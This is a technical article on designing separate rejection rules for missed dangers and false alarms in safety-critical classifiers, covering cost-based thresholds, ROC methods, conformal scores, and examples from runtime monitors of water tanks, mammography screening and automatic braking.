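# Separate rejection rules for false positives and false negatives in safety-critical classifiers

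## What a rejection rule does and why the type of error matters

A binary classifier assigns each case to one of two classes. In safety-critical uses, these are usually the presence and absence of a danger, such as whether a machine can reach an unsafe state or whether a scan shows a tumour. Cases where the danger is present are called positive, and the rest negative. The classifier can miss a danger by labelling a positive case negative, which is a false negative (FN), or raise a false alarm by labelling a negative case positive, which is a false positive (FP).

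An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when it is little better than a guess. A reject option adds a second component, the rejection rule, which uses a measure of the prediction's uncertainty to decide whether to accept or withhold it. A withheld case goes to a fallback, such as a slower exact check, a cautious default action or a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to 1970. *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version for software that monitors a machine while it runs. It uses two rules, one trained to catch false negatives and one trained to catch false positives, which together produce a single decision to accept or reject.

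### A monitor for a controlled machine

One of their test systems is a set of three automatically controlled water tanks. The system is unsafe when the level in any tank leaves a fixed interval. Suppose a learned controller runs the tanks efficiently, but nobody has proved it will keep the levels in range. Engineers often place such a controller inside a Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In this example, engineers have certified the safe controller.

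The monitor has to act before the water levels become unsafe, so it must predict whether the system can reach an unsafe state from its current state within a time limit $T$. To make this precise, engineers model the plant as a hybrid automaton, a mathematical model that combines continuous quantities (water levels) with discrete modes and the jumps between them. A state is positive if at least one possible future from it reaches an unsafe state within $T$, and negative otherwise.

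Some programs try to settle this question by analysing the model. No program can answer it correctly in every case, because the problem is undecidable except for fairly restrictive classes of automata, as *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) notes. In practice, time is the more pressing problem. *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version of the 2019 work, reports that the checker dReal took around four minutes to label 100 states of the water tanks, or about 2.4 seconds per state. A controller that issues ten commands a second has a tenth of a second to do all the work for each command. If the analysis overruns the control period, the safety check has failed for that period. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions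 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) still lists this as a major challenge on embedded hardware.

To avoid waiting for the slow checker, Phan and colleagues ran it in advance and trained a neural network on its answers. For the tanks, Bortolussi and colleagues drew 20,000 states at random, labelled each with dReal, and trained a small network (three hidden layers of ten neurons) on about 70% of them. The rest became the calibration set, which is labelled examples kept out of training and used later to measure uncertainty and set thresholds. In the 2021 experiments, the network and its rejection rule together took about 2 milliseconds per state, roughly a thousandth of the checker's time.

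Precomputing certified safe regions also avoids the delay, without a learned network. Jäger and colleagues compute the regions at design time and only assemble and consult them while their robot drives, which takes 0.028 milliseconds on average. A network lacks the proof that comes with these regions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that a network fitted to reachability data does not automatically inherit the properties of the exact solution. Averaged over five training runs, the water-tank network classified 99.818% of 10,000 new test states correctly and made 18.2 errors, of which 9.6 were false negatives and 8.6 were false positives. At ten checks a second, a monitor would check 10,000 states in under 17 minutes, although a working plant would not visit states as evenly as the random test did.

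### Why a missed danger is worse

If the network labels a positive state negative, the learned controller stays in charge, and a tank may overflow before anything intervenes. The opposite mistake makes the certified controller take over unnecessarily. The levels stay in range, but the plant runs less efficiently until the learned controller resumes control.

Jäger and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in terms of regions. Every certified controller has a set of states from which it can still recover the system. If engineers overestimate that set, the monitor may switch too late for a recovery; if they underestimate it, the monitor switches early and performance suffers. Bortolussi and colleagues accordingly treat false negatives as the most critical errors in safety-critical applications and false positives as less important. False positives still matter, because a monitor that raised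 the alarm at every state would never miss a danger but would make the learned controller pointless.

Adjusting a classifier's threshold can shift the balance between false positives and false negatives without a rejection rule. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a state counts as positive when the number reaches the threshold. Phan and colleagues lower the threshold to reduce false negatives, which increases false positives. But wherever the threshold is set, the network still classifies every state as positive or negative. Rejection adds a third outcome for states whose output is near the threshold, and for any others where the network's answer looks unreliable.

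The meaning of "positive" can differ between papers. In their tutorial *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) call a state positive when it satisfies the safety requirement, so a missed danger is a false positive.

### Counting what a rule rejects and catches

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a monitor labels 1,000 states and gets ten wrong, and a rejection rule withholds 50 of the predictions.

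| | Labelled negative | Labelled positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 4 (FN) | 6 (FP) | 10 |
| Rejected predictions | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Errors among the rejected | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The rejection rate is the share of all predictions that the rule withholds, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Coverage is the remainder, 95%. The detection rate is the share of the classifier's errors that the rule catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. It can also be calculated for each type of error, which gives 75% for false negatives (3 of 4) and 83% for false positives (5 of 6). The overall rate doesn't show how the caught errors divide between the two types. A rule that caught all six false positives but only two of the four false negatives would also have an overall detection rate of 80%.

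A rule that rejects every case catches every error, so a rule's detection rate and rejection rate are informative only when considered together. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes the corresponding trade-off between coverage and accuracy on the accepted cases, and notes that designers typically set a limit on one and maximise the other.

In the water-tank test, the rule from 2019 caught every error, both false negatives and false positives. It rejected 5.97% of the states, about 597 out of 10,000, including some 32 correct predictions for each error caught. On a harder helicopter model with 29 variables, Bortolussi and colleagues rejected 9.88% of the states and caught 33 of 33.2 false negatives and 47.4 of 48.8 false positives (again averages over five runs).

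### The predicted label shows which error is possible

In the table, every false negative is in the first column and every false positive is in the second. This holds for any classifier, because a false negative is by definition a negative prediction and a false positive is a positive one. While the plant runs, nobody has the true label of a state, but the predicted label is always available, and it determines which type of error is possible. A negative prediction can only be wrong by missing a danger, and a positive one only by raising a false alarm. A designer who fears missed dangers more than false alarms can therefore make the rejection rule strict for negative predictions and lenient for positive ones, without any further information about the case.

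However, the columns do not show what share of dangerous states the monitor misses. The four false negatives make up 0.4% of the 900 negative predictions, but 4.1% of the 98 truly positive states in the sample (94 correctly labelled and 4 missed). The monitor's overall error rate is 1%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) distinguishes between counting errors by assigned class and by actual class. A small overall error does not imply a small error within a scarce class, and the gap widens as dangerous states become rarer. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) gives this as one reason for controlling each error type separately.

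With some fallbacks, the predicted label also determines whether a rejection has any effect. Bortolussi and colleagues leave the choice of fallback outside their method, but they mention two candidates, switching to a fail-safe mode and querying the exact checker. If the fallback is the certified controller, rejecting a negative prediction takes control away from the learned controller, as intended. Rejecting a positive prediction changes nothing, because an accepted alarm would have caused the same switch. A rule for false positives is therefore useful only when the fallback can overturn an alarm. For instance, the certified controller could hold the tanks steady for the 2.4 seconds that the exact check takes and hand back control if the alarm proves false.

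In medical screening the fallback is a person, who can overturn either answer. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports on a Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues, who applied a reject option retrospectively to 41,469 mammography exams. They used half of the data to set thresholds and half to test them. Their program outputs a probability of cancer and an estimate of its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the program's decision on whether to recall the woman was final; otherwise two radiologists read the exam. The program decided 38% of the exams alone and rejected 62%, about ten times the rejection rate for the water tanks. Per 1,000 exams, the rates of cancer detection (6.6 against 6.7) and recall (23.6 against 23.9) were nearly the same as when two radiologists read every exam.

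Such a high rejection rate is tolerable because two radiologists would otherwise have read every exam, so each accepted prediction saves work. Verboom also suggested that women might find the approach more acceptable if radiologists reviewed all the recalls the program proposes, along with the uncertain exams. That would mean rejecting every positive prediction but only the uncertain negative ones. This is about the simplest pair of separate rules possible, and it needs only the predicted label and one uncertainty score.

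### The problem as stated in 2019

Bortolussi and colleagues put the task in a form that leaves the type of error open. Write $fn(x)=1$ if the prediction for state $x$ is a false negative and 0 otherwise, $fp(x)=1$ if it is a false positive, and $pe(x)=1$ if it is either. The designer first picks one of these three as the target $e$. The task is then to find a rejection rule $R$, with $R(x)=1$ for "reject" and $R(x)=0$ for "accept", that minimises

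$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\big(e(x)\neq R(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the distribution from which the states come. The rule can disagree with the target in two ways. It can accept a prediction that contains the chosen error, or it can reject one that does not. It may not use the true label of $x$, since computing that label is exactly what takes too long.

Choosing $pe$ gives a symmetric detector, a single rule that treats every error alike. Choosing $fn$ gives an FN rule. A positive prediction cannot be a false negative, so an FN rule makes a mistake whenever it rejects one. An ideal FN rule would therefore reject only negative predictions, and an ideal FP rule only positive ones. The rules that Bortolussi and colleagues train do not enforce this. They take two uncertainty scores as input but not the predicted label, so an FN rule can reject positive predictions.

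In 2019 the group trained one rejection rule for false negatives and another for false positives, then combined them into a global rule using a formula that leans towards rejection. In the journal version two years later, Bortolussi and colleagues used a single rule for all errors in their experiments and described the two separate rules, combined to suit the case at hand, as an alternative. They also noted that a designer could train a rule for false negatives only.

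On the water tanks, the 2019 objective, taken literally, favours never rejecting anything over the global rule that caught all of the network's errors. With $pe$ as the target, a rule that never rejects disagrees with the target on 18.2 states out of 10,000, which are the network's errors. The global rule disagrees on about 579 states, which are the correct predictions it rejected. Never rejecting scores about thirty times better because the formula gives a needless rejection the same weight as an accepted error. No one running the plant would prefer it, since more than half of the 18.2 errors are missed dangers. In training, Bortolussi and colleagues depart from the formula by penalising an overlooked error far more heavily than a needless rejection. The right size for that penalty depends on the consequences of each mistake.

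## Setting the costs that decide which predictions to reject

One way to set that penalty is to assign a cost to each outcome. Let a missed danger cost $c_{FN}$, a false alarm $c_{FP}$ and a rejection $r$, where $r$ covers the slower check or the reviewer's time. Correct answers cost nothing. Once these costs are fixed, the best response to a case depends only on $p$, the probability that it is positive.

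### Where the two thresholds come from

A negative answer is wrong with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. A positive answer is wrong with probability $1-p$ and costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average. Rejection costs $r$ whatever the truth turns out to be. Comparing each answer with rejection gives the rule:

- answer negative if $p < r/c_{FN}$,
- answer positive if $p > 1 - r/c_{FP}$,
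- reject in between.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives the same pair of thresholds from a more general table of costs. The lower threshold does not depend on the cost of a false alarm, nor the upper one on the cost of a missed danger. This is the basic justification for two separate rules. Whoever sets the FN rule needs to know the costs of a miss and a rejection, but not the cost of a false alarm.

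There is room for rejection only if the lower threshold really is below the upper one, which requires

$$\frac{r}{c_{FN}}+\frac{r}{c_{FP}}<1.$$

If a classifier must always answer, its expected cost is highest when both answers have the same expected cost. This happens when the probability of the positive class is $p=c_{FP}/(c_{FN}+c_{FP})$, where either answer has an expected cost of $c_{FN}c_{FP}/(c_{FN}+c_{FP})$. If a rejection costs more than that, answering always has a lower expected cost than rejecting, and the designer needs only one threshold. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) gives this bound and calls it the harmonic mean of the two error costs, though it is half the harmonic mean.

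When both errors cost 1, the thresholds become $r$ and $1-r$, and rejection pays only if $r$ is below one half. This is the classic symmetric rule of Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*: reject whenever the more likely class is not likely enough. Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate. Let the rule accept predictions whose probability of error is at most $t$, and let $R(t)$ be the share it rejects. Raising $t$ slightly releases a few more cases, each wrong with probability $t$, so the error rate grows by $t$ times the drop in rejections. Adding up these steps gives

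$$E(t)=-\int_0^t s\,dR(s).$$

An engineer who trusts the probabilities can therefore estimate the error rate by counting rejections, without any labels.

The symmetric rule can misrank predictions when false positives and false negatives have different costs. It ranks a positive prediction with a 5% chance of error as more doubtful than a negative one with a 2% chance. But if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5, the negative prediction has eight times the expected cost (2 against 0.25).

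Everything above treats $p$ as known, but in practice a classifier estimates it with a score. The score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of positives, so that, for example, 20% of the cases that score 0.2 are positive. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that users can set a threshold on a calibrated score wherever their costs require, and that for any one threshold the score has to be accurate only near it. A rule with two thresholds needs a score that is accurate near both. If a miss costs a hundred times as much as a rejection, one threshold is at $p=0.01$, where the score has to separate a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. Checking this takes a lot of data because so few of the cases in that region are positive.

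### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. There are 10,000 cases in five groups, and the probability $p$ that a case is dangerous is known for each group. A missed danger costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a rejection 1. The classifier predicts positive when $p$ is above 0.5.

| $p$ | Cases | Classifier's answer | Expected errors | Cost of the errors | Cost of rejecting the whole group |
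|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8,000 | negative | 8 FN | 800 | 8,000 |
| 0.02 | 800 | negative | 16 FN | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.2 | 200 | negative | 40 FN | 4,000 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 200 | positive | 60 FP | 300 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 800 | positive | 40 FP | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 64 FN, 100 FP | 6,900 | |

Without rejection, the classifier makes 64 false negatives and 100 false positives, at a total cost of 6,900. The optimal thresholds are $1/100=0.01$ and $1-1/5=0.8$, so the rule rejects all 1,200 predictions in the three middle groups. This leaves 8 false negatives and 40 false positives. The total cost falls to 2,200, including 1,200 for the rejections.

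Only part of the improvement comes from rejection. A cut at 0.5 is right only when both errors cost the same. For these costs, the best single cut under Hu's formula is 5/105, or about 0.048. Moving the cut there turns the 200 cases at $p=0.2$ into alarms and gives 24 false negatives, 260 false positives and a cost of 3,700. Moving the cut therefore accounts for 3,200 of the 4,700 saved, and rejection accounts for the other 1,500. When the two errors have different costs, comparing a rejection rule with a classifier cut at 0.5 overstates the benefit of rejection.

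At these costs, catching the eight remaining misses by rejection is not worthwhile. They are scattered among 8,000 cases, so catching each one would cost 1,000 in rejections, ten times the cost of a miss. A designer who insisted on removing every false negative first would have to reject all 8,000 cases anyway.

The costs don't have to be exact. If the other two costs are held fixed, any cost of a miss between 50 and 1,000 leads to the same 1,200 rejections, because no group lies between the corresponding thresholds of 0.02 and 0.001. With real scores, which are spread more evenly, the number of rejections would change gradually, but an estimate within a factor of two or three may still be good enough.

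Researchers can also ask the people who will bear the errors how bad each kind is. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European survey in which 1,018 women weighed the benefits of screening against its drawbacks. Over 60% of them would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% probability of detecting cancer. On a simple reading, these women would accept nearly seven false alarms for each cancer found, so they consider a missed cancer at least roughly seven times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio could be higher because the survey does not show what false-positive rate they would have refused.

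### When the price of a rejection depends on the truth

A single price $r$ implies that the fallback never makes mistakes and works equally well for every case. Pietraszek allows two prices, $r_P$ for rejecting a positive case and $r_N$ for rejecting a negative one. The comparison is the same as before, though it is easier to write in odds. The rule answers negative if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}<\frac{r_N}{c_{FN}-r_P},$$

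and positive if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{c_{FP}-r_N}{r_P}.$$

Rejection is worthwhile if $r_P/c_{FN}+r_N/c_{FP}<1$.

Suppose the reviewer in the worked example misses one positive case in ten. Rejecting a negative case still costs 1, but rejecting a positive one now costs $1+0.1\times100=11$. The lower threshold rises only from 0.01 to 0.011, but the upper one drops from 0.8 to 0.27. At $p=0.7$, an immediate alarm costs 1.5 on average, while sending the case to the reviewer costs 8. An unreliable fallback is therefore a reason to raise more alarms without review.

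The same formula applies to the water tanks when the fallback is the certified controller. Rejecting a prediction then has the same effect as raising an alarm, so $r_P=0$ and $r_N=c_{FP}$. The two ratios add up to one, and rejection has no advantage over a single well-chosen threshold. This assumes that the network's output is a reliable guide to $p$. If another measure of uncertainty detects errors that the output misses, a rejection rule can still help.

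Hu's general version has six costs, one for each combination of true class and response, but they determine only two thresholds. Quite different cost tables can therefore lead to identical decisions, and nobody can infer from a system's thresholds what cost its designers assigned to a missed danger.

### Finding each threshold on the ROC curve

Many classifiers produce scores that rank cases well but are not usable as probabilities. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, showed how to set both thresholds for such scores using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases labelled positive (the true positive rate, TPR) against the share of negative cases labelled positive (the false positive rate, FPR) as a threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. It starts at (0, 0), where the classifier labels every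 case negative, and ends at (1, 1), where it labels every case positive.

Suppose the rule answers negative below a score of $t_1$, positive above $t_2$, and rejects in between. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are positive. Tortorella maximises a utility, but the argument is the same for costs. The average cost per case is

$$r+A(t_1)+B(t_2),$$

where

$$A(t_1)=\pi(c_{FN}-r)\,\mathrm{FNR}(t_1)-(1-\pi)\,r\,\mathrm{TNR}(t_1),$$
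$$B(t_2)=(1-\pi)(c_{FP}-r)\,\mathrm{FPR}(t_2)-\pi\,r\,\mathrm{TPR}(t_2).$$

Here $\mathrm{FNR}(t_1)$ and $\mathrm{TNR}(t_1)$ are the shares of positive and of negative cases that score below $t_1$. The formula starts from the cost of rejecting everything, which is $r$ per case. Each negative answer saves $r$ but costs $c_{FN}$ if it is wrong, and $A$ adds up these gains and losses. $B$ does the same for positive answers. Because $t_1$ appears only in $A$ and $t_2$ only in $B$, a designer can optimise each threshold separately.

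On the graph, each optimum is the point where a straight line touches the curve's convex hull, which replaces any dents in the curve with straight segments. The costs and the class proportions determine the line's slope. If the best $t_1$ is not below the best $t_2$, rejecting predictions does not reduce the expected cost.

Tortorella tried this on medical data from 768 Pima women, 268 of whom had diabetes. He trained a small neural network on 80% of the records, drew the ROC curve from half of the rest and tested on the other half, so the curve and the test each used only about 77 women. He fixed the cost of a rejection at 12.5 and varied the error costs and the benefits of correct answers over seven settings. The sums of ratios in the table use Pietraszek's condition and count the lost benefit as part of the cost of an error or a rejection.

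| Cost of FN / FP | Benefit of correct positive / negative | Sum of ratios | Thresholds | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 25 | 400 / 200 | 1.86 | no rejection | – |
| 50 / 25 | 200 / 100 | 1.75 | no rejection | – |
| 50 / 25 | 100 / 50 | 1.58 | no rejection | – |
| 50 / 25 | 50 / 25 | 1.38 | no rejection | – |
| 100 / 50 | 50 / 25 | 0.92 | 0.20 and 0.25 | 17% |
| 200 / 100 | 50 / 25 | 0.55 | 0.10 and 0.70 | 49% |
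| 400 / 200 | 50 / 25 | 0.31 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 62% |

In the first four settings, rejection is never worthwhile, because rejecting a woman with diabetes loses the benefit of a correct diagnosis. This raises the effective cost of rejecting her to 62.5 even in the fourth setting. If only the error costs counted, rejection could be worthwhile, since $12.5/50+12.5/25$ is only 0.75. Including the lost benefit is open to question. Tortorella describes the cost of rejection as the cost of a new classification by another system, and if that system gets the diagnosis right, the benefit is not lost.

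The utilities he prints for the last three settings also need correcting. For the figures with rejection, he adds the two classes together without weighting them by size. For the figures without rejection, he appears to use rates from the curve-drawing set instead of the test set. Weighting his test-set rates by class size gives a utility per woman of about 4 without rejection and 5 with it in the fifth setting, −16 and −4 in the sixth, and −56 and −11 in the last. Rejection still gives a higher utility in all three, but only slightly in the fifth.

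### When nobody can put a price on a rejection

The cost of a rejection is often the hardest to set. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) mentions the case where errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. Pietraszek found in his simulations that the chosen rejection cost strongly affects how many cases the rule rejects. He therefore proposed two models that don't need a rejection cost, alongside the cost-based one.

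His bounded-abstention model limits the share of cases rejected and minimises the cost of errors per answered case. It suits a fallback with limited capacity. For example, if 100 cases arrive each hour and a reviewer can handle 10, the limit is 10%. The bounded-improvement model limits the cost of errors per answered case and rejects as few cases as possible. The idea of limiting rejections is older. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits a 1957 paper by Chow with solving both this version and the one with a fixed cost per rejection. With either model, the designer still has to specify how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

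When the number of rejections is limited, Tortorella's method of choosing the two thresholds separately no longer works, because each rejection near the lower threshold leaves one fewer for cases near the upper threshold. The designer must therefore choose the thresholds together. Pietraszek found no general algebraic solution and searched for the best pair numerically.

Franc and colleagues later proved that the best rule has the same form in all three models. It ranks cases by the expected cost of answering them and rejects those above a single level $\alpha$, choosing randomly among cases exactly at that level if necessary. For two classes, the thresholds are $\alpha/c_{FN}$ and $1-\alpha/c_{FP}$. Here $\alpha$ takes the place of the missing rejection cost. Changing it moves both thresholds, so with calibrated probabilities a search over $\alpha$ alone is enough.

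Suppose the reviewer in the worked example can take only 600 cases. Answering costs 20 per case at $p=0.2$, 2 at $p=0.02$ and 1.5 at $p=0.7$. The 200 cases at $p=0.2$ go to the reviewer first, followed by a random 400 of the 800 at $p=0.02$. The level $\alpha$ is 2 and the thresholds are 0.02 and 0.6. The cases at $p=0.7$ now get an automatic answer, although reviewing them was worthwhile when a review cost 1. Capacity for one more review would save $\alpha = 2$, so the budget is too small if hiring a second reviewer costs less than 2 per case.

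Pietraszek tested the models on 15 public datasets with a simple Bayesian classifier. In the cost-based model, rejection had a significantly lower cost than the best single threshold in 152 of 180 runs. The bounded-abstention model achieved this in 179 of 180, but that model assigns no cost to rejected cases, so setting aside the hardest ones is almost certain to lower the average cost of the rest. Limits were also harder to match on new data than in training. The actual share of rejections differed from the intended share by 8% on average, and the actual improvement in cost differed from the intended improvement by 31%.

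### How far to put missed dangers first

Engineers usually give two reasons for weighting false negatives more heavily than false positives. The harm from a false negative may be irreversible, and people may not get another chance to prevent it because nobody checks a negative prediction further. An alarm generally leads someone to take a closer look, which can show that it was false.

Breast screening illustrates both reasons. A woman with a false positive is called back for tests that find no cancer, while a woman whose cancer was missed is not called back. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The main outcome was the number of interval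 cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Kristina Lång, who led the study, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that these cancers are typically more aggressive. In the standard group, 89 of the 93 interval cancers were invasive and 48 were large.

AI support raised the share of cancers found at screening from 73.8% to 80.5%. Interval cancers fell from 93 to 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial is good evidence that misses have serious consequences. It doesn't show how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth, because AI support found more cancers without causing more false alarms. A better reading also would not have prevented every interval cancer, since some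 may have grown after the screening.

In automatic emergency braking, a false alarm can do harm immediately because the prediction triggers the brakes. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles whose front-camera software could brake unnecessarily. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) reports 376 complaints and four crashes in which a following vehicle hit the braking car, with four alleged injuries. According to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026), the company described the software as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes, which amounts to treating a missed crash as worse than a false alarm. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a federal investigation, opened in 2023, into false braking in two makes of truck, with 24 reports of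 crashes, one of them fatal.

These figures show that the cost of a false positive can include injuries and deaths. They do not prove that the tuning was wrong on balance, because they leave out the collisions that the same systems prevented. Braking is also the reverse of the water tank case. If the fallback is to leave the decision to the driver, rejecting a negative prediction changes nothing, since the car would not have braked anyway, so only an FP rule has any effect.

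False alarms can also cause missed dangers later. I.M. Matters' *False-positive mammograms linked with reduced uptake of future screening* (2024) describes a study of 3.5 million American mammograms, 9.8% of which were false positives. Women were less likely to come back for screening after a false positive than after a correct negative result. Hospital staff may start to ignore alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a literature review, lists delayed responses among the effects and notes that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* recalled a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

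The evidence on alarm fatigue is mixed, however. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a study in which the number of alarms needing no action in the previous two hours made no difference to how fast nurses responded. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to reach a patient with a lethal arrhythmia alarm, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They were also about twice as fast when a patient's earlier alarms had required intervention (5.5 minutes compared with 10.7). These nurses seem to have judged which alarms needed a quick response, and by that judgement they would also respond more slowly to a monitor with a poor record.

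The cost model can include this effect. If each false alarm leads to a later missed danger with probability $q$, its full cost is $c_{FP}+q\,c_{FN}$. In the worked example, a $q$ of 5% doubles the cost of a false alarm from 5 to 10, which raises the upper threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves the lower threshold unchanged. Alarm fatigue is therefore a reason to check more alarms before they go out, but not to accept more misses.

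A designer who wants to avoid missed dangers also has to consider how often the fallback would miss them. The radiologists in the standard group of the Swedish trial found 73.8% of the cancers, so two trained readers missed about a quarter. If the reviewer in the worked example has a similar miss rate of 26%, rejecting a case at $p=0.2$ has an expected cost of 6.2, compared with 4 for raising the alarm at once and 20 for accepting the classifier's negative answer. Review is still far better than letting the case through, but overruling the classifier and treating the case as positive has the lowest expected cost.

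## Choosing a measure of the classifier's uncertainty

The cost rule needs a calibrated estimate of $p$, the probability that a case is positive, and a neural network often does not provide one. The network assigns each label a likelihood, and the two likelihoods add up to one. In their journal version, Bortolussi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these likelihoods often fail to match observed frequencies. They also report that the gap between the two likelihoods detected errors poorly in their own first experiments, because the network was overconfident in some of its wrong answers.

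They substitute a pair of scores from conformal prediction, a method that compares each new case with the calibration set. The scores do not estimate $p$, so a designer cannot put them into the cost formulas. Instead, a second classifier learns from past errors which scores should lead to rejection.

### From likelihoods to confidence and credibility

The method starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits a case. Bortolussi and colleagues use one minus the likelihood $f_y(x)$ that the network gives to label $y$ for case $x$:

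$$\alpha(x,y)=1-f_y(x).$$

If the network gives the positive label a likelihood of 0.97, that label scores 0.03 and the negative label scores 0.97.

Before the monitor goes into service, its designers compute the score of the true label for every example in the calibration set and sort the results. Most of these scores are close to zero, because the network is usually right. A score near one means the network strongly favoured the wrong label.

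At runtime nobody knows the true label, so the method tries both. For each label, it counts how many of the $q$ calibration scores are at least as large as the score that the new case would have with that label. The label's p-value is

$$p_y=\frac{\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha(x,y)\}+1}{q+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the new case itself. A small p-value means few calibration examples fit their true labels as badly as this case fits $y$, so $y$ is implausible. The published monitors use a variant that breaks ties at random, while the formula here counts every tie in full.

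Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label. Confidence is one minus the p-value of the other label. Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and the network labels a state negative. If 400 of the scores are at least as large as the negative label's score, and 4 are at least as large as the positive label's, then

$$\text{credibility}=\frac{400+1}{1000}=0.401,\qquad \text{confidence}=1-\frac{4+1}{1000}=0.995.$$

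Confidence is high because only four examples fit their true labels as badly as this state would fit the positive label. The credibility of 0.401 means that about 40% of the examples fit their labels no better than this state fits its predicted label, so the state is not unusual.

Conformal prediction can also return a set of labels, called the prediction region, instead of a single label. The region contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen level $\varepsilon$. For this state, the region contains both labels when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005, only the negative label at $\varepsilon=0.05$, and no labels when $\varepsilon$ is 0.401 or higher. When confidence and credibility are both high, the region contains only the predicted label over a wide range of levels, which is why the monitors reject predictions when either score is low.

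### How the scores relate to the network's output

Let $L$ be the likelihood of the predicted label. That label's nonconformity score is $1-L$, and the other label's is $L$. Credibility and confidence never fall as $L$ rises, so apart from random tie-breaking, they rank cases in the same order as $L$ and the gap between the two likelihoods, $2L-1$. A threshold on $L$ can therefore reject the same cases as any threshold on confidence or credibility.

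This casts doubt on a claim in the group's preliminary paper, *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*, that the likelihood gap separates errors from correct predictions less well than the conformal scores do. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues based the claim on plots of both measures for three systems. The plots use different scales, but the cases fall in the same order, so the gap would catch the same errors at an equal rejection rate.

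The conformal scale has the advantage that its thresholds can be interpreted directly. On average, at most 5% of cases have a credibility of 0.05 or less, provided they resemble the calibration data. A designer whose fallback can handle 5% of cases can therefore set the credibility threshold at 0.05 without searching for a value. Confidence thresholds can also be interpreted directly. In the preliminary paper, Bortolussi and colleagues had 6,000 calibration examples and chose levels of about 1 in 6,000. At that level, the monitor accepts a prediction only if the network gives it a higher score than it gave the wrong label in any calibration example. This rule rejected 43 of 44 errors among 30,000 test states, with rejection rates of 0.55%, 0.84% and 4.78% on the three systems.

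The scores only rescale $L$, so they cannot reveal a mistake that does not show in $L$. With the nonconformity score that Bortolussi and colleagues use, credibility does not measure how likely a state is to come from the same distribution as the training data, although the introduction to their 2019 paper describes it that way. If the network gives a likelihood of 0.9999 to a state unlike any in its training data, credibility is high. A score based on distance would be more likely to flag such a state. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) use one in an experiment in *Classification with Reject Option*, where a case fits a label badly if the nearest example with that label is far away.

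### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the region contains the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, even if the network is inaccurate. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The probability is an average over such draws, so it describes how the method performs over many cases, not the chance that a particular prediction is right.

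The average guarantee does not imply that confidence is the probability that the prediction for a given state is correct, or a bound on that probability, although the papers' informal wording suggests it. Bortolussi and colleagues introduce confidence as this probability and later present it as a bound. Suppose there are 999 calibration examples. In ten of them the network gives its preferred label a likelihood of 0.9, and it is wrong in five of the ten. In the other 989 it is right, with a likelihood above 0.9. If the network gives its preferred label 0.9 for a new state, only the five errors have scores as large as the other label's, so confidence is $1-6/1000$, or 99.4%, even though the network was right in only half of the calibration examples with this likelihood.

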